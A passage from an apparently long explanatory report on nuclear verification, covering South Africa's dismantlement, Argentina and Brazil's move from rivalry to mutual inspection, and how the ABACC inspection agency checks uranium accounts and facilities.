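Inspectors in Iraq at the same time had far stronger legal powers, including the UN Security Council's authorization to go anywhere and question anyone, but the Iraqi government resisted and deceived them. South Africa gave much of its access voluntarily. Stumpf quotes a standing invitation to visit "anywhere, any time, any place - within reason", and Kelley writes that South Africa granted every request to visit other industrial and scientific sites. He estimates that investigating the weapons took only about 30 person-days in the field, although reconciling the uranium figures took hundreds.

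Environmental sampling, which can detect microscopic traces of nuclear material, played almost no part. Inspectors once unexpectedly found HEU at a site for testing explosives and traced it to a workshop that had handled both HEU and natural uranium. In a country that refused access to its workshops, the same particles might have led to years of accusations. Better instruments would have helped with the tails but could not have replaced fifteen years of operating records or the people who could explain them.

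Even after de Klerk's speech, South Africa did not let the IAEA investigate foreign suppliers or the aircraft and missiles that might have carried the weapons. Kelley thought these restrictions were reasonable and found that they did not prevent the IAEA from reaching a conclusion. The IAEA mentioned that South Africa had received tritium in 1977 but did not name the supplier.

The secrecy about suppliers also made the uranium balance harder to check. In 1981 South Africa had imported low-enriched uranium without safeguards, which its plants could have turned into HEU with less work than natural uranium. The IAEA analysed samples and found no evidence that the imports had gone into the enrichment plants, but South Africa withheld the shipping papers that would have let inspectors check how much it had bought.

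Inspectors also needed information from outside South Africa's government, because a government can grant every request for access and still hide things if inspectors don't know which sites matter. Member states had told them about Vastrap, and an American expert briefed the team on what the United States knew before the 1993 visits.

### The programs that inspectors did not verify

South Africa also developed chemical and biological weapons in the 1980s. Heinonen (2016), in *Lessons learned from dismantlement of South Africa's biological, chemical, and nuclear weapons*, notes that only the end of the nuclear program was verified internationally. The biological work violated a 1972 treaty that South Africa ratified in 1975, but that treaty has no inspection body. South Africa ended the chemical program before it ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1995.

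The biological program would have been harder to inspect than the nuclear one, even if South Africa had invited inspectors. Uranium cannot multiply, so inspectors can check whether all past production is accounted for, but someone who keeps a single vial of bacteria can grow more. Missiles had no international inspectorate either. Kelley describes how American personnel came to South Africa under a separate arrangement and destroyed much of its missile capability.

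### The HEU that remains

South Africa could keep the HEU from its weapons for peaceful use under safeguards. It used some to fuel its research reactor and some to make medical isotopes, and it diluted some to low-enriched uranium. It later switched the reactor to low-enriched fuel, and by August 2017 it no longer needed HEU to make the isotopes.

Several hundred kilograms of highly enriched uranium (HEU) remained in 2019, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Civilian HEU Reduction and Elimination Resource Collection* (2019). It was in a vault at Pelindaba under 24-hour IAEA surveillance, but four armed attackers had raided an emergency control centre at the site in 2007, and there was another breach in 2012.

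South Africa regards the HEU as a strategic national asset, although it has almost no civilian use for the material. Its diplomats have linked reducing civilian stocks to whether the nuclear-armed states dispose of their surplus military HEU.

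## How Argentina and Brazil moved from rivalry to mutual inspection

In the 1970s, the Argentine and Brazilian armed forces each had plans for a war against the other. Brazil's planners regarded Argentina as the most likely enemy in a conventional war, and Argentina's planners did not want new roads or bridges near the border that a Brazilian army could use. Both countries later built secret uranium enrichment plants, but by the end of 1991 they had agreed to inspect each other.

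Much of the evidence about how this happened comes from a meeting in Rio de Janeiro in March 2012, where historians questioned former officials from both countries about newly declassified documents. Mallea, Spektor and Wheeler (2015) published the transcript in *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation*. They warn that the witnesses tended to make the cooperation sound smoother than the documents show, because both foreign ministries cite its success when resisting outside demands.

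### Two nuclear industries outside the treaty

Both governments refused to sign the NPT because they considered its exemption for five nuclear-armed states discriminatory. Januário adds in *A plea from South America for diverse perspectives on nuclear politics* that both countries saw nuclear technology as a route to development and international status, so they saw limits on it as limits on their future. They also wanted to keep the right to "peaceful nuclear explosions", which some engineers then hoped to use to dig canals. Because they stayed outside the treaty, IAEA safeguards covered only particular plants and materials, mostly those whose foreign suppliers had insisted on inspection.

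Argentina ran its power reactors on natural uranium and heavy water, the combination Sweden had chosen. It bought the reactors from West Germany and Canada, and it needed the suppliers' consent to reprocess the spent fuel. In 1978 it nevertheless announced a reprocessing plant at Ezeiza, near Buenos Aires.

That year it also began a secret enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu, in Patagonia. The Carter administration had refused to supply enriched uranium for an Argentine research reactor and another that Argentina was building in Peru. The plant used gaseous diffusion, which pumps uranium gas through membranes that lighter molecules pass through slightly more easily. Roberto Ornstein, who ran international affairs at Argentina's nuclear commission, told the Rio meeting that even he did not know about the plant for a long time. When an American diplomat asked to see the site, the commission camouflaged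 it and gave him a false tour.

In 1975 Brazil tried to buy a whole nuclear industry at once. West Germany agreed to build eight power reactors there over fifteen years and to transfer the technology for every stage of the fuel cycle, including enrichment. The drawbacks for Brazil were that the German enrichment method was experimental and turned out to be uncompetitive, and that IAEA safeguards covered everything that came from the agreement.

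In 1979 Brazil started a "parallel" nuclear program outside international safeguards, in which the army, navy and air force each had their own laboratories. The navy made the most progress, using centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas at high speed. It had eight centrifuges running by late 1983 and later built an enrichment plant at Iperó, in the state of São Paulo. According to Mallea and colleagues, Brazil funded the parallel program mainly by trading uranium to Iraq for oil.

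### The evidence for weapons programs

Foreign governments could not tell whether this was preparation for a bomb. US intelligence warned in a September 1982 estimate, quoted in Americas Quarterly's *The Long View* (2015), that if either country built a nuclear device, the other might rush to get a weapon too.

The strongest evidence of military intent comes from Serra do Cachimbo, an air force testing ground in the Brazilian Amazon. In August 1986 the newspaper *Folha de São Paulo* reported that the air force had drilled deep shafts there for nuclear tests. Brazil told Argentina the shafts were for radioactive waste. Ornstein said Argentine specialists doubted this because the site looked unsuitable for permanent storage. Luiz Augusto de Castro Neves, a diplomat who worked on nuclear matters for Brazil's National Security Council, visited the site in 1984 and 1985. He said it had too much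 groundwater for either waste or explosions.

Castro Neves also described a paper in which the air force minister, Délio Jardim de Mattos, proposed a nuclear explosion for 14 March 1985, the day before the military handed over power. Délio thought it would show what the dictatorship had achieved. The paper said Brazil had neither enriched uranium to weapons grade nor separated enough plutonium, and suggested using a small container of highly enriched uranium that Brazil had bought from China for a research reactor. Technicians considered this practically unfeasible. President João Figueiredo, himself a general, dismissed the idea as "Délio's madness".

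Argentina had no known test site. Its army and navy had just lost a war to Britain, and some officers discussed whether nuclear weapons could help them regain the Falkland Islands. It was also developing a missile, Condor II, which Ornstein, who worked for Argentina's nuclear commission, conceded had been a weapon design with nuclear implications. When Raúl Alfonsín became president in December 1983, members of his party suspected the generals had been working on a bomb. His foreign minister led an investigation of the commission, but after about three months of interviews and document checks, the investigators had found only peaceful work. This account comes from Ornstein, whose own employer was under investigation, but the investigators had a political interest in exposing their predecessors.

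In *The Origins of Nuclear Cooperation between Brazil and Argentina*, Spektor (2015) finds that members of the Brazilian armed forces who wanted a bomb never won control of policy. The navy, which came to dominate the nuclear work, argued against weapons and wanted reactors for submarines. He notes that documents about the parallel program are scarce, so this conclusion relies heavily on interviews.

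There is no good evidence that Argentina had a weapons program. It was hedging, and its demand for the right to peaceful nuclear explosions made the hedge more worrying, because a device built to dig a canal could also be used as a bomb. Brazil was hedging as well, but its air force went further and dug a test shaft, which a civilian nuclear industry doesn't need. The air force lacked the material for a bomb and the president's approval, and Castro Neves compared starting with the test site to building a house from the roof down. Brazil thus had part of a weapons program, run by one armed service.

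### What the generals agreed

The two countries' worst quarrel was over the Itaipu dam, which Brazil and Paraguay were building on the Paraná River, 17 kilometres upstream of the Argentine border. Argentina feared that it would ruin plans for its own dam at Corpus, farther downstream.

This dispute also blocked nuclear cooperation. In 1974 Brazil's foreign minister recommended working with Argentina, but President Ernesto Geisel wrote on the memorandum that this had to wait until the two countries resolved their "pending issues", including Itaipu. Between 1967 and 1979 one side or the other proposed a nuclear agreement four times, without success.

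On 19 October 1979 Argentina, Brazil and Paraguay agreed on water levels that allowed both dams to go ahead. This met Geisel's condition. His successor, Figueiredo, had lived in Argentina as a boy during his father's exile, and he wanted to settle the dispute in his first year in office. In May 1980 he became the first Brazilian head of state to visit Argentina since 1935. There he and General Jorge Videla, the head of Argentina's military government, signed a nuclear cooperation agreement.

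The agreement did not commit either country to forgo nuclear weapons or accept inspections. Carlos Castro Madero, the admiral who headed Argentina's nuclear commission, favoured it because he thought open cooperation might persuade foreign governments that neither country had a military program. He expected American pressure to increase and saw cooperation as the only defence against it. Some officers in both armies objected, but the two presidents were generals and could overrule them.

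In practice the cooperation was modest. Argentina lent Brazil uranium, which Brazil repaid in uranium with interest. A Brazilian company made the base of the pressure vessel for Argentina's next power reactor. A plan for Argentina to supply fuel tubes failed because nobody had consulted the utility that ran the Brazilian reactor. The agreement did give specialists on both sides official reasons to meet, which they would need when they designed inspections.

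Argentina's invasion of the Falklands in April 1982 could have undone this progress, because influential Brazilian newspapers and many naval officers were hostile to Argentina. But Brazil, though officially neutral, helped Argentina by representing its interests in London and grounding British military aircraft that landed in Brazil to refuel. *"A verification cotton" between crystals* (2025), a history of the inspection proposals based on archives in Argentina, Brazil and Germany, argues that both armed forces then began to plan for threats from outside South America instead of from each other. Argentina's defeat also brought down its military government.

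### The presidents open their plants

On 18 November 1983, three weeks before Alfonsín took office, Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium. Alfonsín had preferred to let the outgoing generals make the announcement. The last military president, Reynaldo Bignone, had written to Brazil's President Figueiredo with the news beforehand.

The Brazilians were surprised and stepped up their own enrichment work. But a diplomat at their embassy in Buenos Aires studied the power supply at Pilcaniyeu and concluded that it could not run enough compressors to enrich uranium on a significant scale. A few months later another Brazilian diplomat, Roberto Abdenur, informally proposed that both countries renounce nuclear explosions. Argentina was willing, but Brazil's foreign ministry could not win support for the idea at home and withdrew it.

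Brazil's military gave up power in March 1985. The president-elect, Tancredo Neves, fell ill and died before taking office, and his running mate, José Sarney, became president with no popular mandate and little control over the armed forces. That year the army minister, Leônidas Pires Gonçalves, said publicly that Brazil should be able to build a nuclear device because Argentina could. In October, Brazilian military aircraft twice left their planned routes to fly over Pilcaniyeu.

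Alfonsín knew about both, but he still met Sarney the following month at Foz do Iguaçu, near the Itaipu dam. When he arrived, he offered to visit the dam, which Argentina had opposed for more than a decade. The two presidents declared that their nuclear programs were purely peaceful and set up a joint working group of diplomats and nuclear officials. Alfonsín had wanted more and had already proposed inspections. But the group met every 120 days, and it gave the two countries a place to discuss suspicions and, later, the details of an inspection system.

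The news about Cachimbo came nine months later. Argentina asked for an explanation, received the one about nuclear waste and did not press further. Adolfo Saracho, then in charge of nuclear affairs at the Argentine foreign ministry, said that relations were too good to ask for more. Letting the matter rest was risky because the explanation was probably false.

In July 1987 Argentina's president, Raúl Alfonsín, showed Brazil's president, José Sarney, and about a hundred other Brazilians around the uranium enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. Sarney invited him to see Brazil's plant in return, against the advice of Rex Nazaré Alves, the head of Brazil's nuclear commission, who feared growing pressure for openness. Before Brazil announced that year that it had learned to enrich uranium, Sarney sent an adviser, Rubens Ricupero, to tell Alfonsín in person. Ricupero said it was "as if we had tied the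 game", and thought the announcement made an agreement easier because Brazilians who believed their country was behind would have resisted any freeze.

Alfonsín visited Iperó in April 1988, and the working group became a permanent committee. That November Sarney toured the unfinished reprocessing plant at Ezeiza.

The presidential tours verified very little. Ornstein recalled that the presidents could not easily follow the technical explanations, and both sides withheld manufacturing details. Even inspectors can miss things on a visit. South Africa later showed IAEA inspectors the shed at its test site, and they did not learn that it covered a shaft. The presidential tours mattered because they ended the secrecy around the most sensitive plants. Once a president had brought a hundred foreigners into an enrichment plant, his officials could hardly argue that inspectors must never enter it.

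### Inspection plans that came too early

By then others had proposed some form of shared inspection at least four times.

| Year | Proposal | Who would inspect | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | SUDATOM, suggested by West German negotiators | A South American agency modelled on Euratom, Europe's nuclear inspectorate | Brazil was not convinced |
| 1977 | Mutual inspection, suggested by the US congressman Paul Findley | Argentina and Brazil, each in the other's plants | Argentina was interested; Brazil refused |
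| 1985 | Bilateral controls, suggested by Alfonsín | Argentina and Brazil, independently of the IAEA | Brazil accepted only a working group |
| 1986 | A second SUDATOM, suggested by Argentina | A regional agency open to other Latin American states | Left to later governments |

The first SUDATOM proposal was partly meant to help West Germany sell reactors to Brazil, which refused to sign the NPT. A regional inspectorate would have reassured West Germany's critics at a lower cost. Werner Ungerer, the ambassador who promoted the idea, hoped to repeat it in other regions and make West Germany a major supplier of nuclear technology. But Brazil had little reason to join an agency with Argentina while the two countries were disputing the Itaipu dam, and in 1976 it accepted IAEA safeguards on the German-supplied plants instead.

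Findley's plan came closer to what the two countries eventually did. They would renounce nuclear explosives and let each other monitor their plants, without having to sign the NPT. The Argentine generals liked it because it might ease Canada's worries about supplying them. Brazil's foreign ministry dismissed it as the idea of a private individual, and the Carter administration was also sceptical. Mallea and colleagues nevertheless think it had a lasting influence, since Argentina kept returning to the idea and American officials later came to support it. *"A verification cotton" between crystals*, however, describes the extent of that influence as unclear.

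In 1985 the dispute over dams was no longer an obstacle, but Brazilian diplomats suspected that Alfonsín wanted inspections to make Argentina's own secret enrichment work look respectable. Several Brazilian agencies were also competing for control of nuclear policy, and Nazaré did not want foreign inspections to strengthen one of them against another. Sarney was too weak to impose a decision on the military, and this weakness also stalled the 1986 plan. Argentina had left important details of that plan open, including whether inspections would be regular or occasional.

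Brazil was more reluctant than Argentina, under both military and civilian governments. It agreed to inspections only after it had caught up with Argentina in uranium enrichment and had a president who could overrule the armed forces.

### A separate agency instead of two inspectorates

That president was Fernando Collor, who took office in March 1990 after Brazil's first direct presidential election since the dictatorship. Brazil's 1988 constitution already limited nuclear activity to peaceful purposes. On 18 September 1990, Collor went to Cachimbo and threw a spadeful of lime into a shaft to mark its closure. Sarney said in 2005 that he had also ordered the site closed but the military had ignored him. Castro Neves suspected Sarney was trying to make his record look better. Either way, the shafts remained open throughout Sarney's presidency. Closing them removed the clearest sign of military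 intent and showed Argentina that a civilian was now in charge.

Ten weeks later Collor met Argentina's new president, Carlos Menem, at Foz do Iguaçu. They approved a shared set of rules for tracking nuclear material, the Common System of Accounting and Control (SCCC). Specialists from the two nuclear commissions had drafted most of the rules, and they expected each commission to inspect the other country's plants. According to Marco Marzo, a participant who later became secretary of ABACC, the presidents surprised them by announcing a new organisation to run the system.

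Argentina and Brazil chose a joint agency mainly because people realised during the talks, Marzo explained, that any anomaly an inspector found could set the two countries against each other. Anomalies are common because nuclear accounts seldom balance exactly. If Brazil's commission had found a shortage at Pilcaniyeu like the one in South Africa's uranium accounts, Brazil would in effect have been accusing Argentina, which could have responded with its own accusation. A joint agency could first treat the shortage as a measurement problem, and neither government would have to defend the finding as its own.

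ABACC was also meant to be a buffer between the two countries and the rest of the world. Brazilian officials worried that international inspectors might steal industrial secrets. Bernadino Campos, a safeguards expert and former naval officer, compared the agency to cotton placed between two crystals to keep them from breaking each other. But the negotiators did not want to go as far as Euratom, so they kept the national commissions, which would supply and train the inspectors.

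In July 1991 the two countries signed the agreement that created ABACC, in Guadalajara, Mexico. They also agreed to give up all nuclear explosive devices, on the grounds that "at present no technical distinction can be made" between peaceful and military ones. This closed the loophole for peaceful explosions that both had defended since the 1960s, although "at present" let them say they had not abandoned the principle. In December the Quadripartite Agreement brought in the IAEA. Argentina joined the NPT in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, after both had accepted most of its obligations on their own terms.

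### Why the rivalry did not become an arms race

Two military governments signed the 1980 agreement, and Argentina's generals had been open to mutual inspection as early as 1977, so democracy cannot explain how the cooperation began. But it helps explain why inspections followed. Alfonsín wanted better relations with Brazil partly to keep Argentina's armed forces in check, and Collor had the authority to close a site that the unelected Sarney had not managed to close. Democracy mattered most in Brazil, where the military controlled part of the nuclear work in the late 1980s.

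Another explanation is that scientists and engineers played a larger role. Sara Kutchesfahani, writing in Nuclear Engineering International in 2012, argues that experts in the joint working group designed the inspection system and helped persuade both governments to adopt it. Dunlap (2021), in *Rethinking Nuclear Cooperation in Argentina’s and Brazil’s Competition for Prestige, 1972–1980*, finds that technical cooperation advanced even during the quarrel over the dams. In 1974, for example, Castro Neves visited Argentina's Atucha power station with a list of questions about how long the fuel stayed in the reactor, which would show whether its plutonium suited weapons. After five or six questions, the director, Jorge Cosentino, told him not to worry, because the Argentines were not building the bomb.

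Contacts between specialists better explain how Argentina and Brazil could design a working system so quickly in 1990 than why their presidents wanted one. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an ABACC director interviewed in *ABACC to the future* (Dunlap, 2022), said that trust started among engineers and later reached the politicians. But friendly engineers were not enough, since Geisel blocked cooperation in the same year as the visit to Atucha. Nicholas Wheeler also pointed out at the Rio meeting that scientists in India and Pakistan pushed their governments towards the bomb.

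Money and trade explain some of the timing. Both countries faced debt and very high inflation in the 1980s, and their finance ministries thought the nuclear programs wasted money and frightened off investors. Menem and Collor had promised to repair their countries' economies and wanted good relations with the United States and its allies. Menem's government also gave up the Condor II missile and sent its parts to the United States through Spain to hide the transfer from Argentine voters. However, the two countries opened their economies too late for this to explain the steps taken before 1989.

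American restrictions in the 1970s helped push Argentina and Brazil into secret enrichment, the opposite of what the Carter administration intended. They also gave the rivals a common grievance, which brought them together. Carter sent Warren Christopher to Brazil in 1977 to stop the German deal, and Luiz Felipe Lampreia, a former Brazilian foreign minister, recalled that Christopher later called the trip the biggest mistake of his life. The Americans were more useful when they supported the two countries' own plan and helped pay for joint training in nuclear accounting. By 1990, the wish to be accepted by Western governments was also bringing Argentina and Brazil together.

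All of these explanations depend on how much the two countries feared each other. Spektor describes two schools of thought. In the first, the countries faced a security dilemma in which each alarmed the other by developing nuclear technology as insurance, until a weakened Argentina came to terms with a stronger Brazil. In the second, neither country saw the other as an overriding threat. The University of Birmingham's *Workshop on The Origins of Argentina Brazil Nuclear Cooperation* (2012) supports the second view and describes the relationship as a political rivalry that never became a nuclear one. Spektor broadly agrees, but his agreement is not independent confirmation because he ran the Rio meeting with the Birmingham researchers.

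Some evidence supports the first school. Brazil sped up its enrichment work after the Pilcaniyeu announcement, and General Leônidas argued publicly that Brazil had to match Argentina. Mallea and colleagues read such statements as moves in the military's struggle with Sarney, which is plausible but hard to prove. Still, the overflights and the news about Cachimbo gave Argentina good reasons to break off the talks or start a weapons program, and it did neither. Its generals had more pressing enemies in Chile, with which they almost went to war in 1978, and Britain, which they fought in 1982.

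*Por que o Brasil não tem bomba atômica, como propõe Renan Santos?* (Gallas, 2026) quotes the historian Carlo Patti as saying that Brazil has no nuclear weapons because it does not need them, and that it never faced a real threat from Argentina. Renan Santos, a candidate in Brazil's 2026 presidential election, called for work towards a Brazilian bomb, but his reason was to sit at the table with the United States, India, Russia and China. Délio had also argued from prestige in 1985.

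The absence of a mortal threat best explains why neither country built a bomb, because it was already true under the generals and it made the later risks of trusting each other tolerable. It does not explain why they created an inspection agency, which most countries without mortal enemies have never done. That also required a desire to dispel foreign suspicion and nuclear plants similar enough for a fair exchange. Both enrichment plants were small when the presidents opened them, and nobody can say how Brazil would have reacted if Pilcaniyeu had been able to produce enough uranium for weapons.

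## How the Argentine-Brazilian inspection agency works

ABACC, the agency that Argentina and Brazil set up in 1991, has 23 permanent staff and no laboratories. It borrows inspectors from the two countries' nuclear industries and sends the Argentines to Brazil and the Brazilians to Argentina. It checks 75 facilities, five of which enrich uranium, and decides every year whether either country has broken its promise not to build a bomb.

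### Rules, money and people

ABACC applies a set of rules called the SCCC, which has several layers. Marzo, Maceiras and colleagues explain in *30 years of ABACC* that an annex to the 1991 agreement fixes the basics, such as when nuclear material comes under safeguards and when it leaves them. The two countries can change the annex only by amending the agreement. The General Procedures, which ABACC's governing body can update, cover how plants must measure their material, keep records and report transfers. Each plant also has its own manual. How often inspectors visit depends on how much material a plant holds, how fast it produces more and how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon.

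A commission of two Argentines and two Brazilians governs the agency. In 2022, according to Dunlap, each country had one member from its foreign ministry and one from its nuclear authorities. The commission supervises a secretariat of six Argentines and six Brazilians, who run the agency with eleven support staff. An Argentine and a Brazilian lead the secretariat together and swap the titles of secretary and deputy secretary every year. The technical departments also have one official from each country.

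Argentina and Brazil each pay half of the agency's budget, which Dunlap puts at about $5 million a year. Argentina has the smaller economy and took up less of the agency's time in 2024, with 156 inspector-days of work to Brazil's 387 (ABACC, *Annual Report 2024*, 2025). Argentina would pay less if the two countries divided the bill by income or workload, but Brazil could then claim a larger say in how the agency runs.

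In 2024 ABACC had 100 inspectors available, 53 Brazilians and 47 Argentines, and used 55. The inspectors keep their regular jobs and work for ABACC only during missions. Sonia Fernández Moreno, an ABACC director, told Dunlap that its inspectors know the technology of the plants they visit in detail, while IAEA inspectors may not. An engineer who has run a fuel plant is more likely to notice an odd pipe or an implausible production figure.

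But these inspectors are less detached than career officials would be. An Argentine who finds fault with a Brazilian plant knows that Brazilians will soon inspect the plants where he and his colleagues work. That could make him lenient, or strict because he expects the same treatment. Part-time inspectors may also forget a case or be unavailable when a question comes up later, so ABACC requires very detailed reports from them.

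ABACC has no laboratories of its own, so it sends its samples to existing ones in Argentina and Brazil. A sample from Brazil may be analysed in Argentina, or the reverse, which makes it harder for a country to falsify results about its own uranium. These laboratories also take part in international tests in which many laboratories analyse identical samples. ABACC (2025) reported on one round of these tests, which ended with a meeting at IAEA headquarters that October.

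### One inspection from start to finish

A Brazilian fuel factory, for example, describes its layout and equipment in a technical questionnaire long before inspectors arrive for the yearly stocktaking. Inspectors make separate visits to check that the description is still accurate, and ABACC made 61 of these in Argentina and Brazil in 2024. The factory also records every delivery, shipment and change in its uranium. Brazil's nuclear authority passes these accounts to ABACC, which processed 579 such reports from the two countries that year.

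The Argentine inspectors first go to ABACC's headquarters in Rio de Janeiro. Staff there tell them what the factory is doing now and whether earlier visits left any questions open. The staff also give them figures for the stock confirmed at the last inspection, the changes reported since then and the stock that should now be present. The inspectors collect seals, sample bottles and measuring equipment, and agree on what to measure.

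At the factory, the inspectors compare the operator's books with what Brazil reported. They then count the containers and fuel assemblies, check the identification numbers, weigh some items and measure others with radiation detectors. The detectors can estimate how much U-235 an object contains without anyone opening it, which helps inspectors spot a dummy fuel assembly that has the right shape and identification number.

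Measuring everything would take too long, so the inspectors choose items at random. Suppose a store holds 100 fuel assemblies with about 20 kg of U-235 in each. The IAEA's significant quantity for low-enriched uranium is 75 kg of U-235, so a thief would have to replace at least four assemblies with dummies. If the inspectors measure 44 assemblies, the chance that they miss all four dummies is:

(56 × 55 × 54 × 53) ÷ (100 × 99 × 98 × 97) = 0.094

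The inspectors would therefore catch the theft about 91% of the time while measuring fewer than half of the assemblies, provided the operator doesn't know in advance which ones they will pick.

The inspectors take a few samples for a laboratory, which can measure the share of U-235 more precisely than a portable detector. They also wipe surfaces to collect tiny particles of uranium. Before leaving, they check the surveillance cameras and put seals on containers that should stay closed. An unbroken seal saves work at the next inspection because it shows that nobody has changed the contents.

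The inspectors write the first report, in which they note any discrepancy they could not explain and recommend what ABACC should do about it. Staff in Rio then review the report together with the laboratory results and the country's accounts. ABACC then tells the Brazilian authority what it has concluded.

An operator who knows the date of a stocktaking can prepare for it, for example by borrowing uranium from another site to fill a gap. ABACC therefore also makes unannounced inspections and random inspections at short notice. The short-notice inspections are useful at fuel factories because material can arrive and leave between stocktakings. Of the 17 unannounced inspections in 2024, 15 were in Brazil, probably because of its centrifuge plants, since Marzo and colleagues mention special arrangements for unannounced visits to enrichment plants. Operators could change what such a plant produces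 much faster than inspectors could organise a normal visit.

Some work needs inspectors on site for months. ABACC kept inspectors at the Angra 2 power station almost continuously from April to September 2024, while Brazil moved spent fuel into dry storage. Fuel in dry storage is hard to reach and measure again, so if the inspectors had lost track of an assembly during the transfer, they might have had great difficulty confirming later that it was in its container.

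### Balancing the uranium

After the stocktaking, ABACC can calculate how much uranium the plant's accounts fail to explain:

unaccounted material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

Suppose an enrichment plant starts the year with 40 kg of U-235, receives 350 kg in natural uranium and ships out 345 kg in its product and waste. At the end of the year, it measures its remaining stock at 44.4 kg. The unaccounted material is 40 + 350 − 345 − 44.4, or 0.6 kg.

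A difference of 0.6 kg is ordinary and doesn't mean that anyone has taken uranium. Scales and detectors are slightly inaccurate, and some uranium sticks to the inside of pipes. The IAEA expects an enrichment plant to be able to balance its accounts to within about 0.2% of the material passing through. For 350 kg, that is a standard deviation of 0.7 kg.

Inspectors have to choose how large a difference to investigate. If they investigate anything above 1.65 standard deviations, here about 1.2 kg, they will get a false alarm 5% of the time when nothing is missing. They will also have a 95% chance of detecting a real loss of 3.3 standard deviations, or about 2.3 kg. A significant quantity of low-enriched uranium contains more than thirty times as much U-235, so the accounts for a plant of this size are precise enough to reveal the loss of far less than a bomb's worth.

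The IAEA sets the significant quantity for low-enriched uranium at 75 kg of U-235, three times the figure for highly enriched uranium, because a state would have to enrich the material further and would lose some U-235 in the process.

South Africa's balance was far less certain because its operators had measured their waste uranium poorly. ABACC avoids this problem by checking measurements every year, while the uranium is still there and the operators still remember what they did.

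Even good accounting becomes less useful as plants grow, because the uncertainty grows with the amount of material. With an uncertainty of 0.2%, the smallest loss that inspectors would reliably notice reaches 75 kg when about 11.4 tonnes of U-235, the amount in some 1,600 tonnes of natural uranium, pass through a plant between stocktakings. The largest commercial enrichment plants handle more than this in a year, but those in Argentina and Brazil are far smaller.

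A thief who took 1 kg a year would not set off the alarm in most years, but after ten years 10 kg would be missing. If the measurement errors are random, they partly cancel out, and the standard deviation over ten years is only 0.7 × √10, or 2.2 kg, so the missing 10 kg would stand out clearly. Errors from a scale that always reads slightly wrong would not cancel out, so inspectors also test the operator's measuring equipment.

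A more serious weakness is that the calculation covers only the uranium in the accounts. An operator could run undeclared uranium through the plant and remove all of it afterwards, and the accounts would still balance. Inspectors look for this with cameras, surprise visits and surface wipes. If a plant that declares only low-enriched uranium has made HEU, particles of it may remain on the equipment. ABACC took 56 environmental samples in 2024.

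### The IAEA as a second inspector

Under the Quadripartite Agreement, in force since March 1994, the IAEA also applies safeguards to all nuclear material in both countries. It must make its own measurements and reach its own conclusions, while taking account of how well ABACC's system works and avoiding needless duplication of ABACC's work. ABACC sends the IAEA information about its inspections, including the inspection reports.

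ABACC and the IAEA carry out most inspections jointly. They have agreed on about forty sets of procedures for sharing equipment, and ABACC owned 47 of the 80 cameras in place in 2024. They also train together. ABACC (2025) described a December 2025 course on inspecting Brazil's enrichment plants for six inspectors from each agency, held partly at the plant in Resende.

ABACC's leaders would like the IAEA to rely on them more. Marzo, who was ABACC's secretary in 2024, complained in *Future Challenges of Nuclear Non-Proliferation and Safeguards* (2025) that the IAEA had never seriously discussed how to use the findings of regional inspectorates. In 1999, experts convened by the IAEA's director general had proposed ways to do so. Marzo notes that the IAEA has about 300 inspectors for 189 countries. Countries already covered by ABACC or its European counterpart, Euratom, accounted for about 37%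 of the IAEA's safeguards spending in 2023.

He is right that having two sets of inspectors examine the same containers is expensive, but outsiders trust ABACC's findings partly because the IAEA checks them. If the IAEA mostly audited ABACC's paperwork, it would save money but be less able to notice when ABACC was wrong.

### The record, and what happens to a discrepancy

By April 2025, according to Marzo, ABACC had carried out more than 3,500 inspections, more than 350 of them unannounced. The yearly number has changed little, even during the pandemic:

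| | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 114 | 112 | 119 |
| Samples of nuclear material | 34 | 49 | 45 |
| ABACC cameras in place | 34 | 47 | 45 |

Inspectors do more on each visit than they used to. They made 650 measurements with radiation detectors and similar instruments in 2020 and 1,581 in 2024, and the number of seals they applied rose from 805 to 1,265. They also have more material to check. Marzo and colleagues write that over ABACC's first thirty years, the two countries' uranium stock tripled and their plutonium stock grew fivefold, while the number of ABACC officials stayed the same. By 2025, ABACC was responsible for 4,780 significant quantities.

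When the figures don't match, inspectors first look for an ordinary explanation, such as a copying error or a faulty instrument. The urgency depends on the material and the plant. If they can't explain the discrepancy, it may become an "anomaly", which the secretariat must report to the commission. The commission informs the country concerned. If the commission finds that the country has broken the agreement, it informs both governments, and the country must correct the violation.

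If Argentina or Brazil breaches their bilateral agreement, ABACC cannot force it to comply. If the breach is serious, the other country can suspend or end the agreement and notify the United Nations and the Organization of American States. The IAEA can separately report a violation of the Quadripartite Agreement to the UN Security Council.

The commission is the weak point in this procedure. Its members represent the governments, and neither country can outvote the other, so either country's two members could hold up a finding against their own government. Such obstruction is less useful because IAEA inspectors were probably there when the discrepancy was found, and they don't need the commission's permission to report it.

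No serious discrepancy is publicly known. For 2024, ABACC concluded that there was "no evidence of non-compliance" in either country. It doesn't publish how many discrepancies it found or how long it took to resolve them, so outsiders can't tell whether the system has few problems or settles them quietly. Quiet settlement was part of what the founders wanted, but it also means outsiders haven't seen how the procedure works in a hard case.

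### Hidden centrifuges at Resende

Brazil enriches uranium for its power stations at Resende, about 160 kilometres from Rio, using centrifuges that its navy developed. Panels hide the centrifuges from inspectors. In 2004, before the plant opened, the IAEA wanted to see them, but Brazil refused, saying it had to protect its technology. Late that year the two sides agreed on a form of managed access, in which a host may conceal sensitive details if it gives inspectors another way to check what they need to know. The agreement let inspectors examine the pipes and valves leading to and from the centrifuges, but not the centrifuges themselves.

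This can work because all the uranium has to pass through the pipes. If inspectors know every connection, they can measure what goes in and what comes out, take samples to see how enriched it is, and look for extra pipes through which someone could add or remove material. None of this requires knowing how a centrifuge bearing works.

But inspectors who can't see the centrifuges have difficulty judging independently how many there are and how fast they could enrich uranium. In South Africa, an estimate of how much the enrichment plant could have produced was among the IAEA's best evidence. At Resende, such an estimate depends more heavily on what Brazil discloses. Inspectors there are therefore better able to confirm that declared uranium has stayed where it should be than to judge how quickly Brazil could make material for a bomb if it expelled them.

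Industrial competitors also normally keep this kind of secret from each other. ABACC's inspectors at Resende come from Argentina, which has its own enrichment technology, so Brazil has a commercial reason for the panels even if it trusts Argentina completely.

### Fuel for a submarine

Brazil is also developing a nuclear-powered submarine, which would keep its fuel at sea for months at a time. Letting inspectors board whenever they liked would reveal where the submarine was and how its reactor worked.

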